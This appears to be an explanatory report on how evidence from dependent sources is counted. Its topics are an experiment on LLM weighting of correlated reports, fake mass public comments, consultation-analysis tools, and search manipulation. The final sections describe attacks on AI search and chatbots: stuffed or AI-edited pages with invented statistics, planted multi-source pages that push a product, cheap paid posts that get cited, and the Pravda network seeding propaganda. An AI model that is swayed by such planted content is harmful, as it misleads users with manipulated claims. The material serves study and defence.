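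The experiment gives this structure to a hidden fact whose value is 0 or 1. There are two sources, and each takes one reading of the fact, which is right with probability a. Each source then issues three reports of its reading, and each report flips the reading with probability e. The researchers chose a and e so that any single report is right 65 percent of the time:

0.65 = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

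The dependence, δ, varies. It is the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another from the same source is correct. The last column of the table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth.

| Dependence δ | Reading is right (a) | Report flips it (e) | Worth of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 |
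| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 |

To see where 1.702 comes from, compare how likely three agreeing reports are to be right and to be wrong. They are all right if the reading was right and no report flipped it, or if the reading was wrong and all three flipped it. They are all wrong in the two opposite cases. The ratio is

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³]

At δ = 0.3, the three reports multiply the odds by 0.387/0.135, or about 2.87. One independent report multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Since 1.86 raised to the power 1.702 is about 2.87, the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.702 independent ones.

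The later reports add less because they mainly confirm what the source's reading was. At δ = 0.3, the second agreeing report adds 0.527 of an independent report and the third adds 0.176. Even a million agreeing reports could only make the reader certain of the reading, which is itself wrong a quarter of the time, so their total worth can't exceed about 1.77. At δ = 0.6 the limit is about 1.28, and three reports almost reach it. (The formula for the effective number of sources, which is only approximate for yes-or-no reports, gives 1.875 and 1.364 for three reports.)

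### One case by hand

The paper includes a sample prompt with δ = 0.3 and even starting odds. The first source reports 1 three times. The second reports 1, then 0, then 1. The task is to estimate how likely it is that the hidden value is 1.

The first source multiplies the odds by 2.87. In the second source, the 0 cancels one of the 1s, leaving a single report that multiplies the odds by 1.86. Multiplying the two factors gives odds of about 5.33 to 1, or a probability of 84.2 percent.

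A reader who treated all six reports as independent would count five in favour and one against, a net of four. That gives odds of 1.86 to the fourth power, or about 11.9 to 1, and a probability of 92.2 percent, which is 8 points too high. A reader who counted only the first report from each source would have two in favour, which gives odds of 3.45 to 1 and a probability of 77.5 percent, almost 7 points too low.

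Counting only each source's first report also makes the answer depend on the order in which the reports arrive. If the second source's 0 had come first, it would have cancelled the first source's 1, and the probability would have been 50 percent. The evidence would be the same, so the right answer would still be 84.2 percent. Counting the majority of each source's reports as one report gives 77.5 percent in any order.

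### The weights the models used

The researchers gave 2,976 of these cases to two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). They then used the answers to work out how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
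| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |

Opus and Sol gave nearly 6,000 answers between them, and only three missed the exact probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, and its worst error was on copies, where it counted three as nearly three separate reports. Starting from even odds, that weight would raise the probability to about 86 percent, when three copies justify only 65. Luna gave reports too little weight. Its most common answer was the starting probability given in the prompt, with no adjustment for the reports. It gave little weight even to independent reports, so its low weights for copies don't show that it was discounting them for being copies.

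The researchers ran Opus and Sol with a low level of reasoning and turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, so the comparison does not isolate the strength of the models. Haiku could still write out some working before its answer. In a later run on 998 of the cases, with a prompt to give only the answer, the number it got exactly right fell from 375 to 75. Some of the errors that look like poor judgment about evidence probably come from having too little room to do the arithmetic.

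### When counting once helps

A count-once rule lets each source contribute one report, however many it issues. In this experiment, the researchers told the model, for each source, to "use only its earliest original report and count it once". Before running any model, they could calculate how much error this rule causes. The table shows that error for this rule and two alternatives, as the typical distance from the exact probability in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

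| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Count each source's first report | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority once | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Counting each source once is exactly right when its reports are copies, but otherwise it discards good evidence. Using the majority of each source's reports is never worse than using its first report, and is much better when the reports are partly independent. It also does better than counting every report at three of the four levels of dependence. Someone who must choose a fixed rule without knowing how dependent the reports are would do better with the majority.

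The next table shows each model's typical error before and after the researchers added the first-report instruction.

| Model | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 → 21 | 1 → 15 | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 21 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 → 21 | 14 → 16 | 15 → 11 | 18 → 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 → 25 | 22 → 21 | 21 → 19 | 17 → 16 |

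Opus and Sol got worse because they followed the instruction. Their answers matched the rule's output in every case, so they replaced a nearly perfect calculation with a cruder one. In the case worked above, following the rule changes a correct answer of 84.2 percent to 77.5 percent. At δ = 1, where the rule is exact, the instruction didn't change their accuracy because they were already ignoring copies.

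Haiku also followed the rule closely, but it had more room to improve. Its own errors grew as the reports became more alike, while the rule's errors shrank, so the instruction hurt it when the reports were independent and helped it a lot when they were copies. The instruction began to help somewhere between δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.6.

Luna improved without really following the rule. When reports were independent, its answer matched the rule's in 165 of 744 cases, and in all but one of those the rule's answer was the starting probability, which Luna tended to repeat anyway. The instruction seems to have helped by making Luna use the reports a little more often. The improvement is statistically clear only at δ = 0. Whether a model follows a count-once instruction is therefore a poor test of whether the instruction works, because the two models that followed it most closely worsened the most at δ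 = 0, while Luna, which followed it least, improved.

The researchers also tried a gentler note, telling the model that a copy or rewording adds no information, that the value of other reports from the same source depends on how they arose, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models at any level. But it barely helped Haiku with copies, where the typical error fell only from 18 points to 17, compared with 3 under the strict rule.

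The strict rule makes sense for a weak model reading mostly copies, such as reprinted press releases. For a strong model that can identify where its reports come from, the note is safer, and no instruction may be just as good. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* recommends testing the instruction for each model and prompt by comparing answers with and without it on questions whose answers are known.

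Both versions of counting once differ slightly from the Cochrane rule. A model that uses only the earliest STRIVE paper would count the trial once but discard the later paper's findings. The later analysis adds only weak evidence that erenumab works, because it covers the same patients, but it may be the only evidence on a question the first paper did not examine. Krishna and colleagues' grouping prompt handles this better because it lets several reports add detail about a study while counting the study once.

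### What the prompts disclosed

The near-perfect scores of Opus and Sol depend on information that real documents rarely contain. Every prompt gave the starting probability, the values of a, e and δ, and the source of each report. The researchers included these because without them there would be no exact answer to compare with. The experiment shows that strong models can work out the right discount when they are told how dependent the reports are. It doesn't show that they can judge the dependence themselves, which they would have to do with newspaper reports because newspapers don't publish how their errors correlate with those of their rivals.

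In a follow-up on 998 cases, the prompt left out a, e and δ and described the dependence only in words, at one of four levels. Opus matched the exact probability in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched all 998 before. Exact matches are too much to expect, since nobody could recover three decimal places from a verbal description. Both models still gave agreeing reports relatively less weight at the higher of the two middle levels, and Opus's weight at δ = 0.3 was 1.857, not far above the correct 1.702. The models seem able to discount sensibly from a rough description.

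But even this version labelled the reports that shared a source, and another test shows how much such labels can help. The researchers replaced one report with either a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of an earlier one. Opus and Sol gave the two almost identical weight, with a difference of less than a thousandth of what an independent report received. Each copy or paraphrase had its original's identification number, and the prompt explained what that meant, but the six library stories would have no such numbers.

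## Mass comment campaigns and fake reviews

Counting each shared source once works badly for public comments, because a template letter is better evidence of its signers' opinions than of what it claims about a budget. If a thousand residents signed the same letter against closing the library on Mondays, that rule would count them as a single opinion. A summarizer of public comments therefore has to report how many people expressed each view, which gives people a reason to submit comments under invented names.

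### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking content, slowing it down or charging to speed it up. The FCC asked for public comments and received more than 22 million. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

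Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021). That is about 50 cents per comment. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details, to offer people gift cards and other rewards and ask them to join the campaign. According to the attorney general's press release, reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx's *Attorney General James Issues Report* (2021), nearly all the lead generators made up the responses instead. One comment carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

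The organizers mainly wanted a large number of comments. Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes the report's finding that they hoped to give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One executive wanted him to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million.

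The other side had even more fake comments, about 9.3 million. A 19-year-old student submitted more than 7.7 million of these with automated software, and investigators could not trace the other 1.6 million. The student and the industry campaign together account for about 16 million of the 22 million comments, so even an accurate summary of the docket would mostly have described the work of two senders.

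### Why a rulemaking is not a vote

A US agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite "data, views, or arguments" from anyone interested, and consider the replies before deciding. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) says the law governing this process doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both had to read and answer public comments in earlier federal jobs, think a high count can show overall support or opposition but can hide the few comments with information that could improve the rule.

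In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended ways to manage mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), by an ACUS attorney, mentions bot-blocking tests and duplicate-finding software. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that ACUS also suggested agencies welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of identical comments. That format suits a summarizer because it gives the argument once and the number of supporters separately.

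ACUS did not settle whether mass campaigns are useful. Some participants in its discussions wanted to discourage them, arguing that rulemaking is not a popular vote and that the letters only add work. Others replied that the letters provide information about public values and how readily people would comply with a rule. Some defended computer-generated comments because a bot can find broken links and wrong legal citations in a proposal. ACUS returned to the subject in October 2026, when it asked the public how agencies should process comments.

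In Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, campaign groups argued that agencies must not treat genuine mass comments like fraudulent ones, and worried that the ACUS draft might still denigrate the genuine ones as disruptive. The Center for Progressive Reform published a similar argument that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of public preference.

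Judge-Lord's *Chapter 5 Conclusion* reports that agencies are more likely to address concerns about distributive justice (who gains and who loses from a rule) when more people raise them. The number of comments may not be the cause, since a rule with serious effects on poor communities would probably attract more comments and also give the agency more to explain.

A summarizer shouldn't settle this dispute for the agency by leaving the numbers out, or by presenting them as a verdict.

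### Counting the people

Official comment counts are an unreliable measure of how many people commented. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, could state how many people the comment represented, and the site added any number up to 999,999 to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a land management docket, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

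The flaw affected news coverage. McKenzie (2026) and other reporters put the response to a proposed rule on federal grants at nearly half a million comments, but Marcum and Haddad later counted 164,654 posted. They also found a maintenance order for one aircraft model with 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. They could not prove that somebody had inflated the number received, but could think of no other explanation.

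The posted comments can also understate how many people commented. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. For a 2026 rule on which waters federal law protects, it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, including 47 letters that each represented a mass campaign. Marcum and Haddad think those campaigns probably explain much of the gap. A model that read only the posted text would give each campaign roughly the weight of one person. Because the agency has already removed the copies, the summarizer needs to know how many each letter represents to report prevalence correctly.

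Measured support for the grants rule depends on whether form letters are counted. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* covers about 51,000 comments posted by early July 2026, of which 94 percent opposed the rule and 6 percent supported it. Form letters made up about one in eight opposing comments but nearly nine in ten supporting ones, so removing them all would cut the supporting share to about 1 percent. The text alone can't show whether real people sent the supporting letters. If they did, the 1 percent figure leaves out most of the rule's supporters in the docket, and if they didn't, 6 percent is too high.

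### Letters written with AI

Software that searches for duplicates works best when a campaign sends the same text each time. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier noted that investigators caught the fake net neutrality comments because they were relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine.

A campaign in southern California suggests what this might look like. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 to reject rules that would have added fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing custom letters. The board's agenda items typically draw only a handful of comments.

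Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, claims more in its headline than in its text. The article acknowledges that nobody outside the campaign knows how it used AI. District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three knew nothing about theirs. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who would deny writing their comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The board was also under pressure from a federal prosecutor, who had threatened to challenge the rules in court. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have asked for an investigation.

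A comment can be genuine even if AI helped with the wording. Someone who asks a model to turn two angry sentences into a polite letter still holds the view, whereas a handwritten letter sent in a stranger's name is no evidence of what the stranger thinks. An agency could check for fakes better by contacting a random sample of senders than by trying to detect AI-written prose, provided enough of them reply.

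### Software that sorts the responses

Governments now use language models to read the comments too. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its tool, Consult, first proposes themes, which are recurring points in the answers to a question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then marks which themes appear in each response. Officials can explore the count for each theme in a dashboard, alongside the original responses.

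Evaluators score the marking step with F1, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that a reviewer also chose) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found). If a reviewer marks themes A, B and C and Consult marks only A and B, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The figures below come from *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026), the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* and the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

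| Consultation | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Consult saves a lot of time and money. It sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking them. The government plans to roll it out fully in 2027.

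The claim that Consult agrees with people more than they agree with each other needs some caution. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers saw Consult's answer first and changed what they disagreed with, so anything they overlooked counted as agreement. The comparison between reviewers also favours the tool, because two people who edit the same draft in different places will each end up closer to the draft than to each other.

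The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives some idea of how much a tool's score depends on whether the human reviewers saw its answers first. The department's tool scored 0.75 against people who had worked without seeing its answers and 0.93 against people who had corrected them. The two tests used different consultations, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap.

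Consult's results were less stable on answers sent through a campaign website. In the first round, it scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with one reviewer for each response, it scored about 0.86. An increase that large probably came more from the reviewing or the list of themes than from the tool.

Rare points are a bigger concern for a summary. When checking whether Consult ranked themes correctly, the evaluators left out any theme that appeared in less than 5 percent of responses, because small changes in a rare theme's count can move it several places. The remaining themes moved by only half a place on average. That is good evidence about the main themes, but not about a serious objection that only a few people raised. The Department for Transport's tool searches separately for rare themes that matter to policy, called "golden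 insights". Its live trials ended with 749 of these and 480 main themes.

In Cambridge, planners use a tool that summarizes each comment as it is submitted and lets the commenter correct the summary before it goes to the council, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). Commenters can catch misreadings that a reviewer would miss, but this check doesn't establish who they are.

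### Ten thousand comments about a library

Suppose the library plan attracts 10,000 comments. Of these, 9,000 oppose the closure in text that a campaign supplied. Another 960 people wrote their own letters, 560 against the closure and 400 for it. In the other 40 comments, people take no side but point out that the library's boiler also heats the clinic next door and would have to run on Mondays anyway. The £40,000 estimate includes a saving on heating, so it is too high.

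Council staff then check names and addresses, and can match the 9,000 campaign letters to only 5,000 residents, because some people wrote twice and others didn't reply. For simplicity, we assume all the other authors are real. The campaign letters average 200 words, the individual letters 150 and the boiler comments 400. The last column counts only arguments that don't appear in the rows above.

| Group | Comments | Share of all words | Verified people | New arguments |
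|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign letters | 9,000 | 92% | 5,000 | 2 |
| Individual letters | 960 | 7% | 960 | 9 |
| Boiler comments | 40 | 1% | 40 | 1 |

A 200-word summary that gave each group space in proportion to its text would have 184 words on the campaign letter and 15 on the individual letters. The boiler would get fewer than two words. A longer template would give the campaign even more space.

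Weighting by verified person gives a better account of opinion. Of 6,000 people, 5,560 (93 percent) oppose the closure and 400 support it. A raw count of comments gives a similar figure, 96 percent, but overstates the number of known opponents by 4,000. Leaving out the campaign letters would be worse, because the remaining letters are 58 percent opposed and the respondents would look closely divided. Even with weighting by person, a summary of the most common views would omit the boiler comments, because they come from less than 1 percent of the people.

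If the summary gave each of the 12 arguments equal space, the boiler would get about 17 words, enough to explain the problem. But the reader would not know that thousands of people made the campaign's two arguments while perhaps one person made some of the others. Someone could also use a model to invent fifty weak arguments and fill most of the summary with them.

No single ranking can fix this, because nobody can say how many signatures equal one mistake in the budget. The number of people helps the council judge how residents feel. The boiler comment gives the council a claim to check, and one such comment would be enough. Even if all 40 authors heard about the boiler from the same neighbour, the council would still have to find out whether the clinic needs it.

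A good summary would therefore report people and arguments separately. It could state that 5,560 verified respondents oppose the closure and 400 support it, that 5,000 of the opponents signed one campaign letter, and that staff could not match another 4,000 copies to additional people. It should add that the respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't measure opinion in the whole town. It would then list the arguments, with the one about the boiler near the top because it could change the estimate.

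Missing the boiler comments would barely lower an ordinary accuracy score. If a tool marked every campaign letter correctly, averaged 0.8 on the individual letters and scored zero on all 40 boiler comments, its average F1 would still be 0.98. Anyone testing a summarizer on mass comments should score the rare arguments separately.

### Product reviews

Unlike a public comment, a review usually describes something the writer observed. If 60 of 200 buyers report that the zip on a bag broke, that is evidence about the zip as well as their opinions. The number of buyers with the problem is often what a shopper most wants to know.

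Summaries can be poor at reporting which opinions are common. In *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023), Christopher Malon scored summaries of Amazon reviews by how many reviews agreed with each statement, giving no credit for trivial or repeated statements. Summaries written by people scored only slightly better than extracts chosen at random from the reviews, and earlier summarizing software scored worse than people. A program that selected sentences to raise the score did twice as well as people.

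But a summarizer that reports prevalence accurately will also pass on the effect of fake reviews. If the seller of the bag buys 300 five-star reviews, the share of reviews that mention a broken zip falls from 30 percent to 12. A summary might then change from "many buyers" to "some buyers", although the number of complaints is the same. Removing copies won't help if the fakes are all worded differently. Counting only confirmed purchases would help more, though a seller can get around that by secretly refunding buyers who leave praise.

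A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. A British law has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. It also prohibits publishing information derived from reviews in a misleading way, which seems to cover AI summaries.

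## Keyword stuffing and copied web pages

Web publishers have manipulated search engines since the 1990s, first by repeating keywords on a page and then by adding links to it, much as sellers buy fake reviews to inflate their ratings. This affects language models because a model that answers from the web receives only the pages a search system selects.

### Counting words

Early web search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, much as Luhn's program ranked sentences. But unlike Luhn's engineers, a shop selling valves could gain by writing "valve" more often than it needed to. Site owners filled their pages with popular search terms, a practice known as keyword stuffing. Some put the terms in white text on a white background, so that only the search engine would read them.

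BM25, a ranking formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in London in the 1990s, limits how much a page can gain this way, and many search systems still use it. For each word in a query, a page scores

rarity × f × (k1 + 1) / [f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L)]

Rarity is higher for words that appear in fewer documents, f is the number of times the word appears on the page, and L is the page's length divided by the average length. The constant k1 controls how quickly repeats lose value, and b controls how much the formula penalizes long pages.

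With k1 at 1.2, rarity at 1 and length ignored (b = 0), the score for f mentions is 2.2f/(f + 1.2). One mention scores 1, two score 1.38, ten score about 1.96 and a hundred about 2.17. The score always stays below 2.2. Stuffing raises the score even less when length counts. With b at 0.75, ten mentions on a page twice the average length score 1.82.

The limit also makes sense for pages without keyword stuffing, because a tenth mention of "valve" gives a searcher little new information. A language model's attention to a repeated passage also levels off, but in the earlier worked example it did so more slowly, reaching half its maximum at nine copies, compared with 1.2 mentions for BM25.

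But BM25 applies its limit to each page separately. If one person writes a hundred pages that each mention a term once, they count as a hundred results with a score of 1 each, because the formula doesn't account for who wrote them.

### Counting links

Links seemed harder to fake, because other people had to make them. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, described PageRank, which treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves well recommended:

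page's score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (total, over the pages linking to it, of each page's score divided by its number of links)

A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. Suppose somebody makes a hundred such pages, each with a single link to the valve shop. The shop's score rises by 100 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75, from 0.15 to 12.9. A second hundred would add another 12.75, because this formula has no ceiling like BM25's.

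Groups of pages built for this purpose are called link farms. They resemble the guru's followers, because they would link to the shop whether or not its valves were any good. Search companies now try to discount bought, exchanged or generated links, which requires working out which pages depend on each other. Bara proved that no rule can always do this from the text alone, but search companies have other evidence, such as when the pages appeared and how they link to one another.

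### Retrievers that compare meanings

Many systems that supply documents to language models now use dense retrievers instead of relying on matching words. A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning, then ranks passages by how well their lists match the query's. In principle this should make keyword stuffing pointless, since repeating a man's name doesn't change the meaning of a passage.

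In practice, repetition still helps a passage score higher, as Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They compared two passages for each of 250 questions, such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?" Both passages contained the sentence with the answer and two other sentences, which named Maher in only one of the passages. The retrievers tended to give that passage the higher score. In another comparison, scores rose with the number of mentions and fell with the length of the passage, as they do in BM25.

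A passage with three sentences about Maher probably is more relevant to a question about him, so this preference isn't clearly a mistake. It was also weaker than the retrievers' preferences for short passages, exact spellings and answers near the beginning.

The preferences did more harm when combined. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote short passages that named the subject twice and then gave a sentence about it that didn't contain the answer. The competing passage contained the answer, but between two blocks of unrelated sentences. None of the eight retrievers ranked the passage with the answer higher in more than 8 percent of pairs, and two did so in only 0.4 percent. When the researchers added a false answer to the short passages, GPT-4o answered less accurately with one of them than with no document. The unrelated text made this a harsh test, and the results don't show how much of the damage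 came from repetition.

### Stuffing a page for an answer engine

Answer engines, such as Perplexity and ChatGPT's search, retrieve web pages and write answers that cite some of them. Site owners now edit their pages to get more prominent citations, which Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) called generative engine optimization in *GEO*. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question and had it write an answer. Then they used a language model to edit one of the five pages in nine ways, and checked how each edit changed the page's prominence in the answer.

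They measured visibility in two ways. The first was the page's share of the words in the answer, with more weight on earlier sentences. The second was GPT-3.5's rating of how relevant, influential and noticeable the page's citations were, rescaled to match the first measure. They also tested some of the edits on Perplexity.

| Edit | GPT-3.5, share of answer | GPT-3.5, rating | Perplexity, share of answer | Perplexity, rating |
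|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| More keywords | 17.7 | 20.2 | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 | 32.1 |

Aggarwal and colleagues found that keyword stuffing lowered a page's share of the answer by 8 percent with GPT-3.5 and 9 percent on Perplexity, while adding quotations raised it by 41 and 21 percent, respectively. They conclude that stuffing offers little or no benefit. The ratings are less clear, since stuffed pages were rated 14 percent higher than unedited ones on Perplexity. However, Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, reports that stuffing had no effect or a negative one in multiple benchmarks.

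Martinez also stresses that the five pages were already in the model's context, so the experiment could not show whether an edit changed a page's chance of being retrieved. Fayyaz and colleagues found that repeated names help at the retrieval stage. Stuffing could therefore reduce a page's share of an answer and still help the page by getting it into the context. However, in SAGEO Arena, a test that included retrieval, edits to the body of a page cut its presence in the top 20 results by about 9 percent and its citations by 6 percent.

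Martinez describes another test, C-SEO Bench, in which only 3 of 54 combinations of edit and subject area produced a significant gain. Gains also shrank as more competing pages adopted the same edit.

The more successful edits have a different problem, because an added statistic can raise a page's visibility even if it is false. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples, the editing model added "a staggering 70% increase" in robot use to a sentence that had contained no figure, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5 percent. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the numbers in 400 rewritten descriptions of invented products against the products' specifications. Their check flagged 86 descriptions, including all 80 produced by adding statistics.

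Kong and colleagues also put the descriptions on live web pages and asked answer engines to rank six versions of each product. The most successful method repeatedly revises the text in response to its rankings. Its version ranked first for 76 percent of brands on ChatGPT with GPT-6 and for about two thirds on Grok and Gemini, while chance alone would give 17 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, ranked the same version last on average. So wording can still sway some strong current systems, though the researchers supplied the page addresses and did not test keyword stuffing.

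### One publisher, many pages

The closest successor to the link farm is a set of pages that seem to come from different people. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) would describe such a set as one source spread over many records.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a framework called SearchGEO to test how models respond to these pages. They gave 13 models 44 requests for advice about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product or service, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8 percent of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4 percent.

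The researchers then varied the number of planted results for Gemini 3 Flash. Showing one, two or three copies from the same supposed institution made little difference. When the results seemed to come from different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, the success rate rose from 39 percent with one to 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. With three results, their position in the list had no significant effect.

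Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the diversity of sources rather than repetition. The pages appeared to the model to come from different sources, but one party had written all three, so a reader who knew this would count them as one. The result fits Metales and colleagues' finding that reprints persuaded small models more when they carried the names of different outlets.

Another arrangement, in which a forum post cited a review and both cited a forged authority, succeeded in an average of 37 percent of cases across the 13 models. That compares with 25 percent for three seemingly separate sources and 14 percent for the forged authority alone. The citations openly showed that the pages were not independent, which should have made the review and the forum post less convincing.

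SearchGEO guaranteed the planted pages a place in the results, so it doesn't show how hard it is to get one. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested this by publishing 27 articles on ordinary public sites and questioning ten AI search services for a week. Eight services cited the articles about a concept the researchers had made up. Once a service started citing them, the articles appeared in 63 percent of its answers about that concept. For an already widely discussed matter of opinion, the figure was 19 percent.

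Publishing more articles brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. In a separate test, one article got 24 citations, five got 65 and twenty got 128. Twenty articles therefore got about five times as many citations as one, whereas a word mentioned twenty times scores only about twice as much in BM25 as a word mentioned once. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a different invented topic for each number of articles.

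The choice of site seemed to matter more than the number of articles. In five paired comparisons, a single article on a site that the services often cited was always noticed first. On sites they cited less often, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations in a week.

Liu, Hong and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm put up 13 posts within half an hour, and one AI search service cited the firm's work within another hour. We can't tell from one purchase how often this works, but the posts cost about a dollar each, compared with the 50 cents that the broadband industry paid for each fake net neutrality comment.

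### The Pravda network

The best-known real case is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites seem independent but mainly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. As with the six local papers that used one press release, repetition across these sites is weaker evidence than independent reports from 150 newsrooms would be.

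In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33 percent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, they repeated the false claim in 33.5 percent of cases, identified it as disinformation in 48.2 percent and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2 percent.

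NewsGuard concluded that the network deliberately targeted AI systems rather than human readers. Its report quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found the network's material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, which did not disclose the network's Russian links. Wikipedia articles cited the sites too, so copied stories could enter a model's training data through a more respectable source.

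The following month, other researchers ran an audit that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support the false claim.

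All 34 answers responded to narrow questions, such as those about specific claims concerning biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics that reliable outlets have barely covered, so a search returns whatever else exists. They argue that if the network had influenced the models in general, its sites should also have appeared in answers to broad questions.

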